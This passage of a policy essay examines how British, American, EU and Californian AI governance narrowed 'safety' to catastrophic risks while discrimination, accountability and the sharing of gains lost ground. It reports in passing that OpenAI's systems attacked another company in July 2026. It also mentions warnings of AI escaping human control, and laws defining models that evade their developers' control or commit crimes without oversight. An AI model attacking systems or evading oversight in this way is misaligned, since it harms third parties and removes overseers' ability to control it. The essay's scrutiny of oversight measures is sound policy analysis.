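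Those two positions are compatible, since a company can prepare for a problem it thinks people exaggerate. The $250 million is suitable for research and trials, but it would provide little compensation, because a million workers sharing it would get $250 each.

A second idea is public ownership. In June 2026 OpenAI was discussing with the Trump administration whether the American government might acquire a stake in the company, though neither side had disclosed terms. A hypothetical 5% stake at the November valuation of $1.25 trillion would be worth $62.5 billion, or roughly $180 for each American. Voters would have more say over that money than they have over the foundation's grants. But a government that profits from an AI company has less reason to restrain it, and a state that relied on such income might need its citizens less. OpenAI also promised to benefit all of humanity, and people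 outside the United States would get nothing from this stake.

A tax on profits would apply to every AI company, including those that have made no promises, and a legislature could set and later change the rate. The revenue could pay for wage insurance or retraining for people like the four clerks, even if no one could prove that a particular system had eliminated their jobs. A majority of legislators would have to be willing to pass the tax over the companies' objections, and countries where the companies book little profit would collect little from it.

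## What governments did when they dropped the word safety

Governments can also give a public body the job of dealing with harms that AI companies neglect. The AI safety institutes that Britain and the United States announced in late 2023 have since dropped "safety" from their names, and so have the international summits that Britain began that year. With the change of name, the institutes narrowed their subject, while the summits widened theirs. Comparing them gives a rough test of whether a wider framing does more for fairness, accountability and the sharing of gains.

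### Britain's institute gives up bias

Rishi Sunak, the prime minister who founded the British institute, wanted it to study everything from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to "the most extreme risks of all", according to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*. On 14 February 2025, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed it the AI Security Institute. Ten days later, Kyle (2025) wrote to the chair of the House of Commons science committee that it would "not focus on issues such as bias or freedom of speech". It would concentrate on chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. He kept loss of control on the list, citing the International AI Safety Report's warning that danger might come from the models themselves.

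Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches the social effects of data and AI, told The Independent that the government had promised to tackle a range of harms through its AI Safety Institute, and that it was now unclear whether anyone had a plan for them. He pointed to scandals over biased AI in Australia, the Netherlands and Britain. Andrew Dudfield of the fact-checking charity Full Fact told UKTN, a technology news site, that it was "simply incorrect" to treat bias and transparency as inessential to safe AI. He feared that if the government stopped asking what data goes into models, the largest internet platforms would decide that out of public view.

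Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, an American research group, had a different objection. She welcomed signs that the renamed government institute might examine the use of commercial models in defence, where an enemy could exploit their weaknesses or extract sensitive training data. But she warned that superficial checks "under the banner of security" could lead to such systems being approved before they were ready, and she wanted evaluators independent of industry partnerships. Her concern is a version of the false reassurance claim, because even an institute that studies only security could mislead people about it.

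A spokesperson for Kyle's department told UKTN that bias and freedom of speech "have never been priorities for the Institute". Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, said that it had focused on security from the start. These statements do not match what Sunak promised, but they may accurately describe what the staff did. If so, there was little research on bias for the new remit to end, but the remit made it harder for anyone to ask the institute for more.

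The institute continued to study some social harms. In December 2025, researchers from the institute and several universities published an experiment in *Science* in which nearly 77,000 people discussed politics with 19 language models. Training models to persuade made them up to about 51% more persuasive, and the methods that worked best also tended to make their claims less accurate. This research addresses misinformation, one of the social harms that Sunak named, but it also fits a security remit because a hostile government could use a persuasive model to interfere in an election. A security institute has less reason to study hiring tools, which can be biased without any hostile actor being involved.

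### Who deals with bias instead

Kyle wrote that his department was dealing with bias in other ways. He named the Fairness Innovation Challenge, a competition that offered up to £400,000 for projects to reduce bias, and work on AI assurance, methods of checking that a system is trustworthy. These measures help organisations that already want fair systems, but they don't allow anyone to investigate an employer who doesn't care about fairness.

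Regulators can do that, though Kyle did not mention them. The Equality and Human Rights Commission enforces the Equality Act, which bans discrimination whether or not a computer is involved. The Information Commissioner's Office enforces data protection law. In November 2024 it published the results of audits of companies that make AI recruitment tools. Some tools let recruiters filter out applicants with certain protected characteristics, and others guessed applicants' gender or ethnicity from their names. The office made almost 300 recommendations to the companies.

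In February 2026, both regulators and Ofcom, which regulates communications, gave evidence to members of Parliament. Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told* reports that they considered the law on discrimination largely adequate but lacked the money and staff to enforce it, so they mostly react to problems after they occur. They also have no power to approve or block an AI product before it goes on sale.

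The equality commission's budget has been £17.1 million since 2012, which its chair, Mary-Ann Stephenson, said was equivalent to a 35% cut. It would now need about £26 million to buy what it could in 2012. The latest national budget provided another £500 million for testing frontier AI, for cyber defences that use AI, and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. That is 29 times the commission's annual budget, although it pays for much more than the institute and may cover several years. The difference does not show that AI funding displaced the commission's funding, because the commission's budget had already been frozen for 11 years when the government founded the institute.

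Existing regulators can get results when they act. When Meta launched a personal AI agent called Muse in Britain in late 2026, the Competition and Markets Authority reminded companies that consumer law applied to it, and Meta made its terms fairer to customers, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *This week's Tech-law round-up*. The authority could read the terms because they were public. But a rejected job applicant often does not know that an AI system assessed her, so a regulator that waits for complaints may never hear about her case.

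### Two committees ask for legal powers

Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights has made the most detailed British case for a wider approach. Its report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (September 2026), draws on more than 70 written submissions and ten hearings. The committee heard about systems that profile prisoners in ways that disproportionately affect Black and minority ethnic people, and systems that flag workers for disciplinary action without reasonable cause. It objected that developers can pass legal liability to the organisations that use their systems, even though those organisations often have fewer resources and are worse placed to spot the risks.

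In *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks posed by AI* (2026), the Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI bill with stricter duties for riskier systems. The bill should ban some uses, after public consultation on the details, and require prior approval for others that pose a high risk to human rights. Organisations would have to disclose when they use AI systems with significant effects on people, and a single independent regulator would take complaints and punish offenders. The committee also warned that having a person somewhere in the process does not by itself amount to meaningful human involvement. Under these rules, the rejected applicant would know that AI had played a part in the decision and could complain to the regulator.

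Even with this wide framing, the report covers severe risks such as loss of control, citing the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's systems attacked another company, according to Mondaq's *What Should AI Regulation Look Like*. Mondaq's *Joint Committee On Human Rights Publishes Report On The Regulation Of AI* explains that the committee's proposed prohibitions extend to developing very powerful systems such as artificial general intelligence. Albergotti argued that no agency could handle so much. The report doesn't show that one could, since listing many harms is far easier than hiring people who understand them all.

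Two months later, a House of Commons committee started from safety and reached some of the same conclusions. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) identifies ten gaps in British safeguards. Most concern powers over the most capable models, such as access for outside testers and the power to stop a release. But the committee also found that people harmed by AI lacked adequate means of redress, and it considered a framework of digital rights as part of the solution. It wanted ministers accountable to Parliament, rather than companies, to decide which risks society should accept. A new regulator, separate from the institute, would enforce the limits and could pause dangerous training or suspend a service, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*.

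Both committees noted that the AI Security Institute depends on voluntary cooperation from developers, which affects how much was lost when its remit narrowed. If bias had remained in the remit, the institute's scientists could have tested new models for the prejudice against African American English that Hofmann and colleagues found, but they could not have forced a developer to fix it. Their results might still have helped regulators with legal powers but few technical staff.

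The existing regulators preferred a body to coordinate them over a single new AI regulator, because AI has so many uses that people who know each field are best placed to supervise it there. Shami Chakrabarti, a Labour member of the House of Lords, compared AI with medicines, which no developed country would leave without a dedicated regulator. But a medicines regulator approves a drug for particular conditions, whereas the same language model may screen job applicants in one office and summarise medical notes in another. A general regulator could set duties for the company that makes the model while the existing regulators continued to supervise its use.

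The government took longer than the two months it had to respond to the human rights committee. According to the Society for Computers & Law, it then made no commitment to a dedicated AI bill, a statutory oversight body or legal powers for the institute, and said it would keep the existing framework under review. In a letter of 23 September, Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, had already told the Commons committee's chair that the "overriding priority is the safety and security of the British people". Narayan (2026) also said that all possible interventions remained under consideration. Alex Sobel, who chairs the human rights committee, said that waiting to see what happens in such a fast-moving industry means noticing growing risks too late, according to TRT Haber's *İngiliz Parlamentosu’ndan yapay zeka yasası çağrısı*.

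### America's institute becomes a standards centre

In June 2025, US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He complained that others had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. The center would make voluntary agreements with developers, test models for dangers involving cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons, and assess foreign AI systems. It would also oppose foreign regulation the government considered burdensome for American companies.

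Fairness had already lost ground at the American institute. In March 2025, new instructions to its outside research partners dropped earlier references to AI safety and fairness and asked for work on reducing "ideological bias". In Britain, Kyle at least said that other people would deal with discrimination. The American instructions replaced discrimination with ideological bias, which is a different problem, since a model that treats Republicans and Democrats equally can still reject a woman because of her dialect.

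Work on the risks of AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks continued after both name changes. Governments that disagree about regulation can still agree that they don't want an enemy to use AI against them, and they can test AI systems for these dangers without regulating how employers hire.

### Summits from Bletchley to New Delhi

The summits moved in the opposite direction. The first, at Bletchley Park in November 2023, was mainly about the most capable models, although its declaration also mentioned fairness, privacy and bias. The second, in Seoul, added innovation and inclusivity to safety. The Paris summit of February 2025 dealt with public-interest AI, work, the environment and international governance as well as safety, and the New Delhi summit a year later took "People, Planet and Progress" as its themes.

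| Summit | Who endorsed the main declaration | Most specific result |
|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Summit, Bletchley, 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Several governments and companies agreed that governments should help test new models before release |
| AI Seoul Summit, 2024 | 10 countries and the EU | 16 companies promised safety frameworks with limits on severe risks |
| AI Action Summit, Paris, 2025 | About 60 countries, but not Britain or the United States | Governments, foundations and companies put an initial $400 million into public-interest AI |
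| AI Impact Summit, New Delhi, 2026 | More than 80 countries and international organisations, including Britain and the United States | Companies promised to share data on how people use AI and to improve tests in more languages |

The Seoul promises were the firmest in the series. Each company promised to publish a framework before the Paris summit and to define the level at which a severe risk became intolerable. If it could not keep a model's risk below that level, it would not develop or deploy the model. No court could enforce these promises, and each company set its own threshold, but outsiders could check whether the framework had appeared on time and whether the company had followed it.

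The Paris declaration contained nothing similar on inclusion. The countries that signed it wanted to narrow digital divides, avoid concentrated markets and make AI good for workers, but they set no minimum for how many people should gain access or what a displaced worker should receive. The $400 million was a more tangible result than most declarations produce, but the contributions were voluntary and nobody had a duty to give more.

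The New Delhi promises on testing came closest to a duty of fairness. Better tests in more languages could reveal problems like the ones Abdullah and Orji found in Nigerian Pidgin. But the companies set no minimum performance for models in any language, so a company could keep its promise by measuring a gap without closing it.

One reason for the difference is who made the promises. In Seoul, companies promised to control models they build, while governments in Paris discussed wages, markets and electricity, which other ministries, parliaments and voters also help decide. Firm commitments on those subjects would have cost governments money or restricted companies they wanted to attract. The wider summits therefore do not prove that inclusion is too vague for firm commitments. A government could, for example, promise to pay for AI tutoring in a certain number of schools, which anyone could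 count.

According to The Independent, Britain said it refused to sign the Paris declaration because the text lacked "practical clarity" on global governance and did not address "harder questions" about national safety. Britain renamed its own institute the same week. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called the Paris summit a missed opportunity and wanted more urgency about security threats. He also wanted more attention to economic disruption, so he was asking for more than a return to the Bletchley agenda.

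The complaint that the summits lost sight of severe risks has some merit. The Seoul frameworks were due by the Paris summit, but the Paris declaration set no consequence for companies that had missed the deadline. A summit lasts only a few days, so one subject can displace another, and the wider agenda may have displaced safety. But severe risks continued to receive attention, because scientists kept producing the International AI Safety Report, which began at Bletchley.

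Britain now wants to make safety central again. The prime minister, Andy Burnham, warned a parliamentary committee that AI might soon improve itself without human control, according to an account 10 Downing Street published shortly afterwards, on 1 December 2026. He plans to use Britain's presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027 to negotiate a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety. The compact would aim to ensure that people can control AI and step in when it goes wrong, that developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly, that independent experts can check developers' work, and that the public can be confident AI does good.

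Burnham has brought back the word "safety" without the subjects that Kyle removed in 2025. None of the four aims mentions discrimination or the sharing of gains. He did argue for democratic accountability, saying that "elected governments serving the public" must shape the technology's future. The first aim is that "AI does what we want", but its meaning depends on whether "we" are the AI's operators or society as a whole, which is Korinek and Balwit's distinction between direct and social alignment.

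### The White House accord

The United States had no comprehensive federal law on frontier AI in the autumn of 2026. In June, President Trump had ordered officials to set up a voluntary system for reviewing the most capable models before release. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) reported in August that the government was not publishing its rules. The *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026) asked the White House to release them so that Congress could see them while writing its own rules and the public could oversee the government. Even people who want safety to cover only weapons and loss of control have reason to support that request, since they cannot tell whether a secret review is strict enough.

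On 29 September, Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* lists the head of Microsoft and the founder of Amazon among the attendees who did not sign. The accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court, though Trump called it "morally binding".

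The companies agreed to four layers of checks. Internal controls would monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, especially regarding cyberattacks and biological or chemical threats, and would stop the models from breaking into other systems. A team within each company would make sure the controls work, and an outside auditor or evaluator would also check them. An independent committee of the company's board would receive the reports and see that the company fixes any problems.

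The accord therefore covers much of AI safety in the narrow sense, but its four layers don't cover discrimination, privacy, jobs or how companies should share their gains. Companies had promised more in July 2023, when their voluntary commitments to the Biden administration included research on harmful bias and privacy. But a company can easily keep a promise to do research without changing a product. The 2026 accord covers fewer subjects and gives each company more definite tasks, as the Seoul promises did.

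The accord is weaker on accountability. It does not create a government-appointed auditor or specify a single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. The companies will meet regularly to set the standards themselves. Each company hires its own auditor, who reports to a committee of the company's board. An auditor who wants to be rehired may hesitate to be strict, and voters cannot remove anyone involved.

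IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that the signatories expect the steps to give the public "confidence that the technology is operating as intended". That is a narrow basis for confidence, because the AI system that led to four insurance clerks losing their jobs in the earlier example operated as intended, and so did the hiring tool in Deepak P's essay. If employers came to treat a clean audit as proof that a system was fair, the accord would support the false reassurance claim. The signatories had only begun to arrange their audits in December 2026, so there is no evidence yet of how employers will interpret them.

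On the day of the accord, Trump also ordered federal officials to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, cites a poll in which 53% of respondents preferred the old term and 9% the new one. The order did not change existing laws, but it asked officials to draft a legal definition of the new term within 60 days. If Congress adopted a definition limited to the most capable systems, any law that relied on it might not cover an ordinary hiring tool.

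In October, Trump set up a "Super Intelligence Force" of senior officials to consult companies, consumers, public interest groups and religious organisations. It must report on the risks and opportunities within 120 days, by about 1 February 2027. The consultation gives people outside the industry a chance to raise subjects missing from the accord, though the officials need not adopt their suggestions. Congress is also considering the FRONTIER Act, which contains many of the accord's principles and could make them legal duties.

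The accord now has deadlines. After a meeting on 3 December, the White House said that the companies had agreed to form their internal teams and hire outside auditors by the end of 2026, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They also committed to minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027. They will "aim" to have their board committees review compliance by the same date. Outsiders will be able to see whether a company has hired an auditor, but they will learn much less about its models if the auditor's findings go only to the board.

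## Which risks count in the European Code of Practice and in California law

The European Union and California have gone further than the White House accord by passing laws that require developers of the most capable models to manage severe risks. The laws define those risks differently, and neither definition clearly includes discrimination. The usual defence is that other laws deal with discrimination.

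### What makes a risk systemic

The EU's AI Act, which came into force on 1 August 2024, has separate rules for AI systems and for the models inside them. A system is a product with a particular use, such as software that ranks job applicants, and the Act classes recruitment as a high-risk use. A general-purpose model can do many tasks, such as writing recipes or computer code. The companies that build these models have their own duties, which are heavier for models with "systemic risk".

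Under the EU AI Act's *Article 3*, a systemic risk must meet three conditions. It must be specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because the models could foreseeably harm public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale through the products that companies build on the models.

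Discrimination violates a fundamental right, so it meets the second condition. It may not meet the first, because language models were biased long before they were very capable.

A separate rule determines which models the heavier duties cover. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic calculations). The European Commission can also designate smaller models, for example because they have many users.

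Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires the companies behind these models to test them, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. It does not list the risks. A company can show that it complies by relying on a code of practice or by persuading the Commission in some other way. The Commission therefore appointed independent experts to write a code with advice from companies, universities and campaign groups.

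The final *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out how companies that sign it must assess and reduce systemic risks. A company first identifies the systemic risks of its model. Any risk it leaves out at this step does not go through the later ones. It then analyses each identified risk, using tests and scenarios of how the harm could happen, and compares the results with limits it has set in advance. If a risk is unacceptable, the company adds safeguards and assesses the model again. It must do all this before it puts the model on the EU market, and report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these companies.

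### From six required risks to four

According to the law firm DLA Piper's *EU AI Office publishes a first draft*, the first draft of the Code, from November 2024, named six risks: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, the use of models to automate AI research, manipulation, and large-scale discrimination. The draft required companies that signed to base their risk assessments on this list, according to the law firm A&O Shearman's *European Commission publishes first draft of GPAI Code of Practice*.

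CDT Europe, a digital rights organisation in Brussels, found even this too weak because the draft covered only "large-scale illegal discrimination". It feared that the word "large-scale" would lead companies to neglect small minorities, and it pointed out that existing equality law leaves out some grounds, such as socio-economic status. It wanted the Code to cover bias in any decision with legal or similarly significant effects on a person, which would have included Deepak P's rejected applicant.

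CDT Europe also argued that companies have limited staff, so they would concentrate on the risks at the top of the list and give less attention to the others. The top risks included cyberattacks and biological weapons, for which CDT Europe thought the evidence was thin. Its point about limited staff still stands, but its doubts about cyberattacks look much weaker since OpenAI's systems attacked another company in July 2026.

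The drafters removed discrimination from the required list in March 2025. This is how its position changed:

| Version | What a company had to do about discrimination |
|---|---|
| First draft, November 2024 | Assess it, if illegal and large-scale |
| Second draft, December 2024 | Assess it |
| Third draft, March 2025 | Assess it only if foreseeable and specific to high-impact capabilities |
| Final Code, July 2025 | Consider it, then assess it fully if it meets the definition of a systemic risk |

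The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) kept four required risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber offence; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. It put discrimination on a second list, for "potential consideration", along with privacy, the environment, democratic processes and child sexual abuse material. Strictly, companies still had to assess any risk on the second list that was foreseeable and specific to high-impact capabilities. But the drafters wrote in their commentary that companies "may choose to assess" these risks, and most readers took them to be optional.

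The drafters said they limited the required list to risks specific to high-impact capabilities because the Act's definition requires it. They also considered the other risks serious, but thought that the Act's rules on AI systems, together with EU laws on data protection, online platforms and digital markets, would deal with them better.

### Whether bias is specific to advanced models

The politicians who had negotiated the AI Act protested to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology. They argued that the drafters had confused the question of which models face the heavier duties with the question of which risks those duties cover. A model's capabilities help decide whether the duties apply. Once they do, in the negotiators' view, the company has to assess all the model's risks to fundamental rights and society, including those that come only from widespread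 use.

*Human Rights are Universal, Not Optional* (Lazaro Cabrera, Caroli and Harris, 2025) supports this view with the example of R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. By DeepSeek's account, R1 took too little computing power to reach the Act's threshold, but the Commission could still designate it as posing systemic risk because it has many users. DeepSeek could then sign the Code and do nothing about bias, even though bias does more harm when a model has more users.

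The Act's wording supports the drafters more than their critics admit, because "specific to the high-impact capabilities" is part of the definition. The critics rely on Recital 110, an explanatory passage that lists harmful bias and discrimination among possible systemic risks. A recital helps lawyers interpret a rule but cannot override it. Still, the definition also mentions fundamental rights, and that mention would have little effect if hardly any threat to rights counted as specific to those capabilities.

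CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) tries to meet the condition directly by citing Hofmann and colleagues' finding that larger language models were more prejudiced against speakers of African American English. This is evidence that bias can grow with capability, but it doesn't show that bias is specific to the most advanced models, because the smaller models were prejudiced too.

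Applied strictly, this test might also exclude some of the required risks. Manipulation is on the list, for instance, yet people can use fairly weak models to write scams. The drafters could reply that only an advanced model can manipulate large populations through long, personal conversations. But then a company should also have to ask whether an advanced model can discriminate in ways that a weaker one cannot.

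Both sides cited international practice, which the Act requires the drafters to take into account. CDT, like Lazaro Cabrera and colleagues, cited the International AI Safety Report of 2025, which covered privacy and bias. Yoshua Bengio led that report and also chaired one of the Code's working groups. The comparison is now somewhat weaker because the report's second edition narrowed its scope too.

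Critics also suspected commercial pressure. Lazaro Cabrera and colleagues report that a participant at a workshop on the draft spoke of reducing demands on AI companies so that Europe would not miss out on innovation. One anonymous remark is weak evidence about why the drafters changed the list, but because the Code is voluntary, they had a reason to avoid terms that companies would refuse to sign.

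### What a company must now do about discrimination

The final Code of 10 July 2025 was a compromise. It kept the same four required risks but made companies consider others that had been optional. When a company lists possible risks, it must draw on examples that include discrimination, privacy, economic security and democratic processes. It then decides which of the listed risks are systemic. The appendices, which the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces, make the Act's three conditions "essential characteristics". Growth with a model's capabilities or reach counts in favour of including a risk but isn't enough on its own.

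Suppose a developer finds that its new model rates people lower when they write in a dialect. The developer must put discrimination on its initial list of risks. If its older and weaker models had the same fault, it can conclude that the risk is not specific to high-impact capabilities and exclude it. But suppose the new model can also infer people's ethnicity from a few lines of standard prose, which no earlier model could do, and treats them worse as a result. The developer would find it much harder to exclude that risk, and would have to set a limit for it and test the model against that limit.

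The final text also lists concentration of power as an example, which the third draft did not. This risk may pass the test more easily than bias does, because the scenarios in *AI-Enabled Coups* depend on systems that surpass the best human experts, so the danger comes from the capabilities the Act covers. The Code could therefore do more for democratic accountability than for fairness, if the AI Office asks companies to justify leaving this risk out.

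Even a firm duty to assess discrimination would have applied to few companies. The experts who chaired the work on safety wrote it assuming that only about 5 to 15 companies would have systemic-risk duties. No draft of the Code would have covered makers of small, specialised hiring tools. The duty would have helped job applicants mainly where an employer's software runs on one of the largest models.

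### The companies' own safety frameworks

The four risks that the Code requires developers to address closely resemble those in the frontier safety frameworks they had already written for themselves. *Whose Safety?* describes how these frameworks came to focus on the same risks, namely weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. If tests show that a model could give a novice serious help with a biological weapon, for example, the company must strengthen its safeguards before release.

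Most frameworks have no such rule for discrimination. The exceptions are Nvidia's, which includes a review of large-scale unlawful discrimination, and that of Cohere, a Canadian developer, which covers harm in ordinary use by people with no bad intentions, including discriminatory outcomes. *Civil society’s urgent warning*, a joint letter to Virkkunen from rights organisations and researchers, found only one company framework that set out to address human rights in a meaningful way.

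A rule of this kind is hard to apply to discrimination, because a model doesn't become capable of it at a particular moment. But a company could base the rule on a measurement instead, for instance by refusing to supply a model for recruitment if its selections in a standard test failed the four-fifths rule. The threshold would be debatable, as thresholds for biological weapons are, and the company would need to repeat the test for different jobs and languages.

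The Code resembles the frameworks, probably because they influenced it. According to the joint letter, supporters of the third draft argued that compliance would be easy because many companies were already using such a framework. Companies first decided which dangers deserved formal rules, and experts then wrote a public code that those companies could accept. In this way, a narrow idea of safety can limit the law. The experts' legal argument might have led them to the same four risks anyway, so the frameworks' influence is hard to measure.

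### Leaving rights to other laws

The drafters' second reason is that responsibility should be divided, a defence Peter Kyle also used in Britain when he assigned discrimination to other parts of government. The company that builds a model deals with the dangers that only it can control, and an employer that uses the model to hire people is responsible for hiring fairly. A developer cannot know every use of its model, while an employer has records of who applied and who was hired.

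CDT went through the laws that were supposed to cover the rest and found limits in each of them:

| Law | What it offers | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act's rules for high-risk systems | Risk management, checks on data for bias | Many systems built on large models are not high-risk |
| AI Act's fundamental rights assessments | A review of effects on people before use | Only public authorities and some private organisations must carry them out |
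| General Data Protection Regulation | Limits on the use of personal data | Whether it applies to a trained model depends on the case |
| Digital Services Act | Assessments of risks to rights | Covers only platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU |
| Digital Markets Act | Limits on the conduct of dominant platforms | Has no duty to assess risks to rights |

Some of these gaps matter less to a job applicant than they seem to. The first does not affect her, because recruitment is a high-risk use. CDT also argues that the maker of hiring software may escape its duty to manage bias that comes from the underlying model, because the duty covers only risks the maker can reasonably reduce through design or by giving adequate information. That seems too pessimistic, because choosing a model is part of designing the software, and the maker can choose another.

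But the software maker needs information to choose well. Under the third draft, a developer had to document how it checked its training data for bias but did not have to share that documentation with the companies that build products on the model. A thousand software makers might each have to search for a fault that the developer had already found. A developer could publish its bias tests at little cost, and employers would still be responsible for checking their own results.

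*It’s complicated* (2025), a study of fairness and discrimination in the Act, finds that the requirements for checking a high-risk system's data and monitoring its output are often inconsistent, and questions whether some of the calculations are feasible. It also finds the rules for general-purpose models vaguer than the rest of the Act and recommends more specific methods of auditing and testing.

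### Sixteen months without the hiring rules

The defence depends on the other laws being in force. Duties on general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, and a year later the Commission gained the power to enforce them with fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. According to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union*, the rules for high-risk uses such as recruitment were originally due on 2 August 2026. But a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus took effect a few days earlier. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that it moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as machinery.

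For 16 months, the Commission can fine a developer that fails to manage the risk of biological weapons, while no rule in the Act requires an employer to check whether its hiring software is biased. Under equality law, an applicant who shows facts that suggest discrimination can still make the employer prove that there was none, and data protection law gives her a right to information about some fully automated decisions. But she has to suspect a problem and bring a case. The postponed rules would require companies to look for the problem before anyone complained.

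Rules on catastrophe went ahead while rules on discrimination were delayed, as the displacement claim would predict, but the causes look different. When the Commission proposed the delay in November 2025, it said that the technical standards companies needed to comply were not ready. European governments had also become worried about falling behind the United States and China, and the American government was complaining about EU regulation of its technology companies. In July 2025, the heads of more than 40 European companies had asked for a two-year pause covering both the rules that were later delayed and the rules on general-purpose models.

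Safety could still have played an indirect part. The Code was ready in time to guide developers, but the standards for high-risk systems were not. If officials had assigned their best people to frontier models instead of the standards, safety work would have displaced other work within a fixed budget. The Code's chairs asked for 100 of a proposed 200 staff working on the Act to go to the AI Office's safety unit. But industry-led bodies write the standards, and they had missed their deadlines partly because the work was difficult. Staffing records from 2024 and 2025 would be better evidence of displacement than the order in which the rules took effect.

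Deepak P suggested in 2024 that talk of safety had already weakened the AI Act. Little in the Act's history supports this. The Commission's first proposal, in April 2021, treated recruitment as high-risk, and the final law does too. The European Parliament proposed assessments of fundamental rights in June 2023, just after the open letters about extinction, and a reduced version became law. Negotiators did exempt some systems in high-risk areas that pose no significant risk, but they did so to spare companies unnecessary work. His remark fits the Code of 2025 better, since its drafters removed discrimination from a list of risks that must be assessed and kept four that are central to AI safety in the narrow sense.

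With the Omnibus, legislators also closed a gap. Rights organisations had objected when the third draft made child sexual abuse material and sexual images of people without their consent optional risks. The Omnibus bans AI practices of this kind from 2 December 2026. A specific ban is clearer than a duty to assess a risk, and it doesn't depend on whether a company considers the harm "systemic". Legislators found this ban easier to agree on than rules for hiring, which would have required them to decide how large a difference between groups is acceptable.

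### Fifty deaths or a billion dollars

California is home to most of the leading American AI companies, and its legislators have also covered catastrophic risks and everyday decisions in separate laws. Their first bill on catastrophic risks, SB 1047, applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required developers to take precautions against harms such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. He objected that it regulated models by their size and cost, whether or not anyone used them for critical decisions, and warned that this could give the public a false sense of security. Deepak P makes the same claim about false reassurance, and Newsom offered no more evidence for it than Deepak P did.

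A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which relies more on transparency. Large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and follow it, report serious safety incidents to the state, and protect employees who warn about risks. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million in penalties for each violation.

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage to property, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing at least one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; evading the control of its developer or user; or, without meaningful human oversight, carrying out a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person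 did it.

If hiring software unfairly rejected 100,000 people, and each lost $20,000 in wages before finding other work, their losses would total $2 billion, twice the $1 billion threshold in SB 53. The law would not treat this as a catastrophe, because lost wages are not damaged property, the rejections are not a single incident, and ranking applicants is not on its list of behaviours. A legislator could reasonably reply that California has other laws for employers. But the size of the harm does not explain its exclusion, and the rejected applicants would have reason to care whether those other laws work.

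### California's limits on automated firing

The legislature passed one such bill in the same session. SB 7, which its supporters called the "No Robo Bosses Act", would have stopped employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss a worker, and would have required them to tell workers and many job applicants that they used such systems. Newsom vetoed it in October 2025, two weeks after he signed SB 53. He thought the notice requirement was too broad and would have covered harmless tools, and he wanted to see first how new state regulations worked.

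California's AI safety and workplace bills followed similar paths, a year apart. Newsom vetoed a broad safety bill in 2024 and signed a narrower one in 2025. He vetoed a broad workplace bill in 2025, and in September 2026 he signed limits on firing workers by AI alone. Nothing in his published reasons suggests that he held back the workplace law because of the safety law, although the timing makes it look as though safety won and workers lost.

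The regulations he mentioned help Deepak P's applicant more than either law does. Under California's civil rights rules, the ban on employment discrimination has explicitly covered automated systems since October 2025, and employers must keep the related records for four years. Those records could provide the selection rates an auditor needs. From January 2027, state privacy rules will also require many businesses to tell people when they use automated technology for significant decisions such as hiring, and to explain its role on request.

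The new limits on firing leave employers a lot of discretion. A manager who receives a list of 40 names from an AI system and approves all of them in ten minutes can claim that a person made the decision. The Joint Committee on Human Rights warned about this in Britain, and California courts will have to decide how much thought a human decision requires. The insurer in the earlier example could easily comply by having its managers study the figures for weeks and then dismiss the four clerks themselves.
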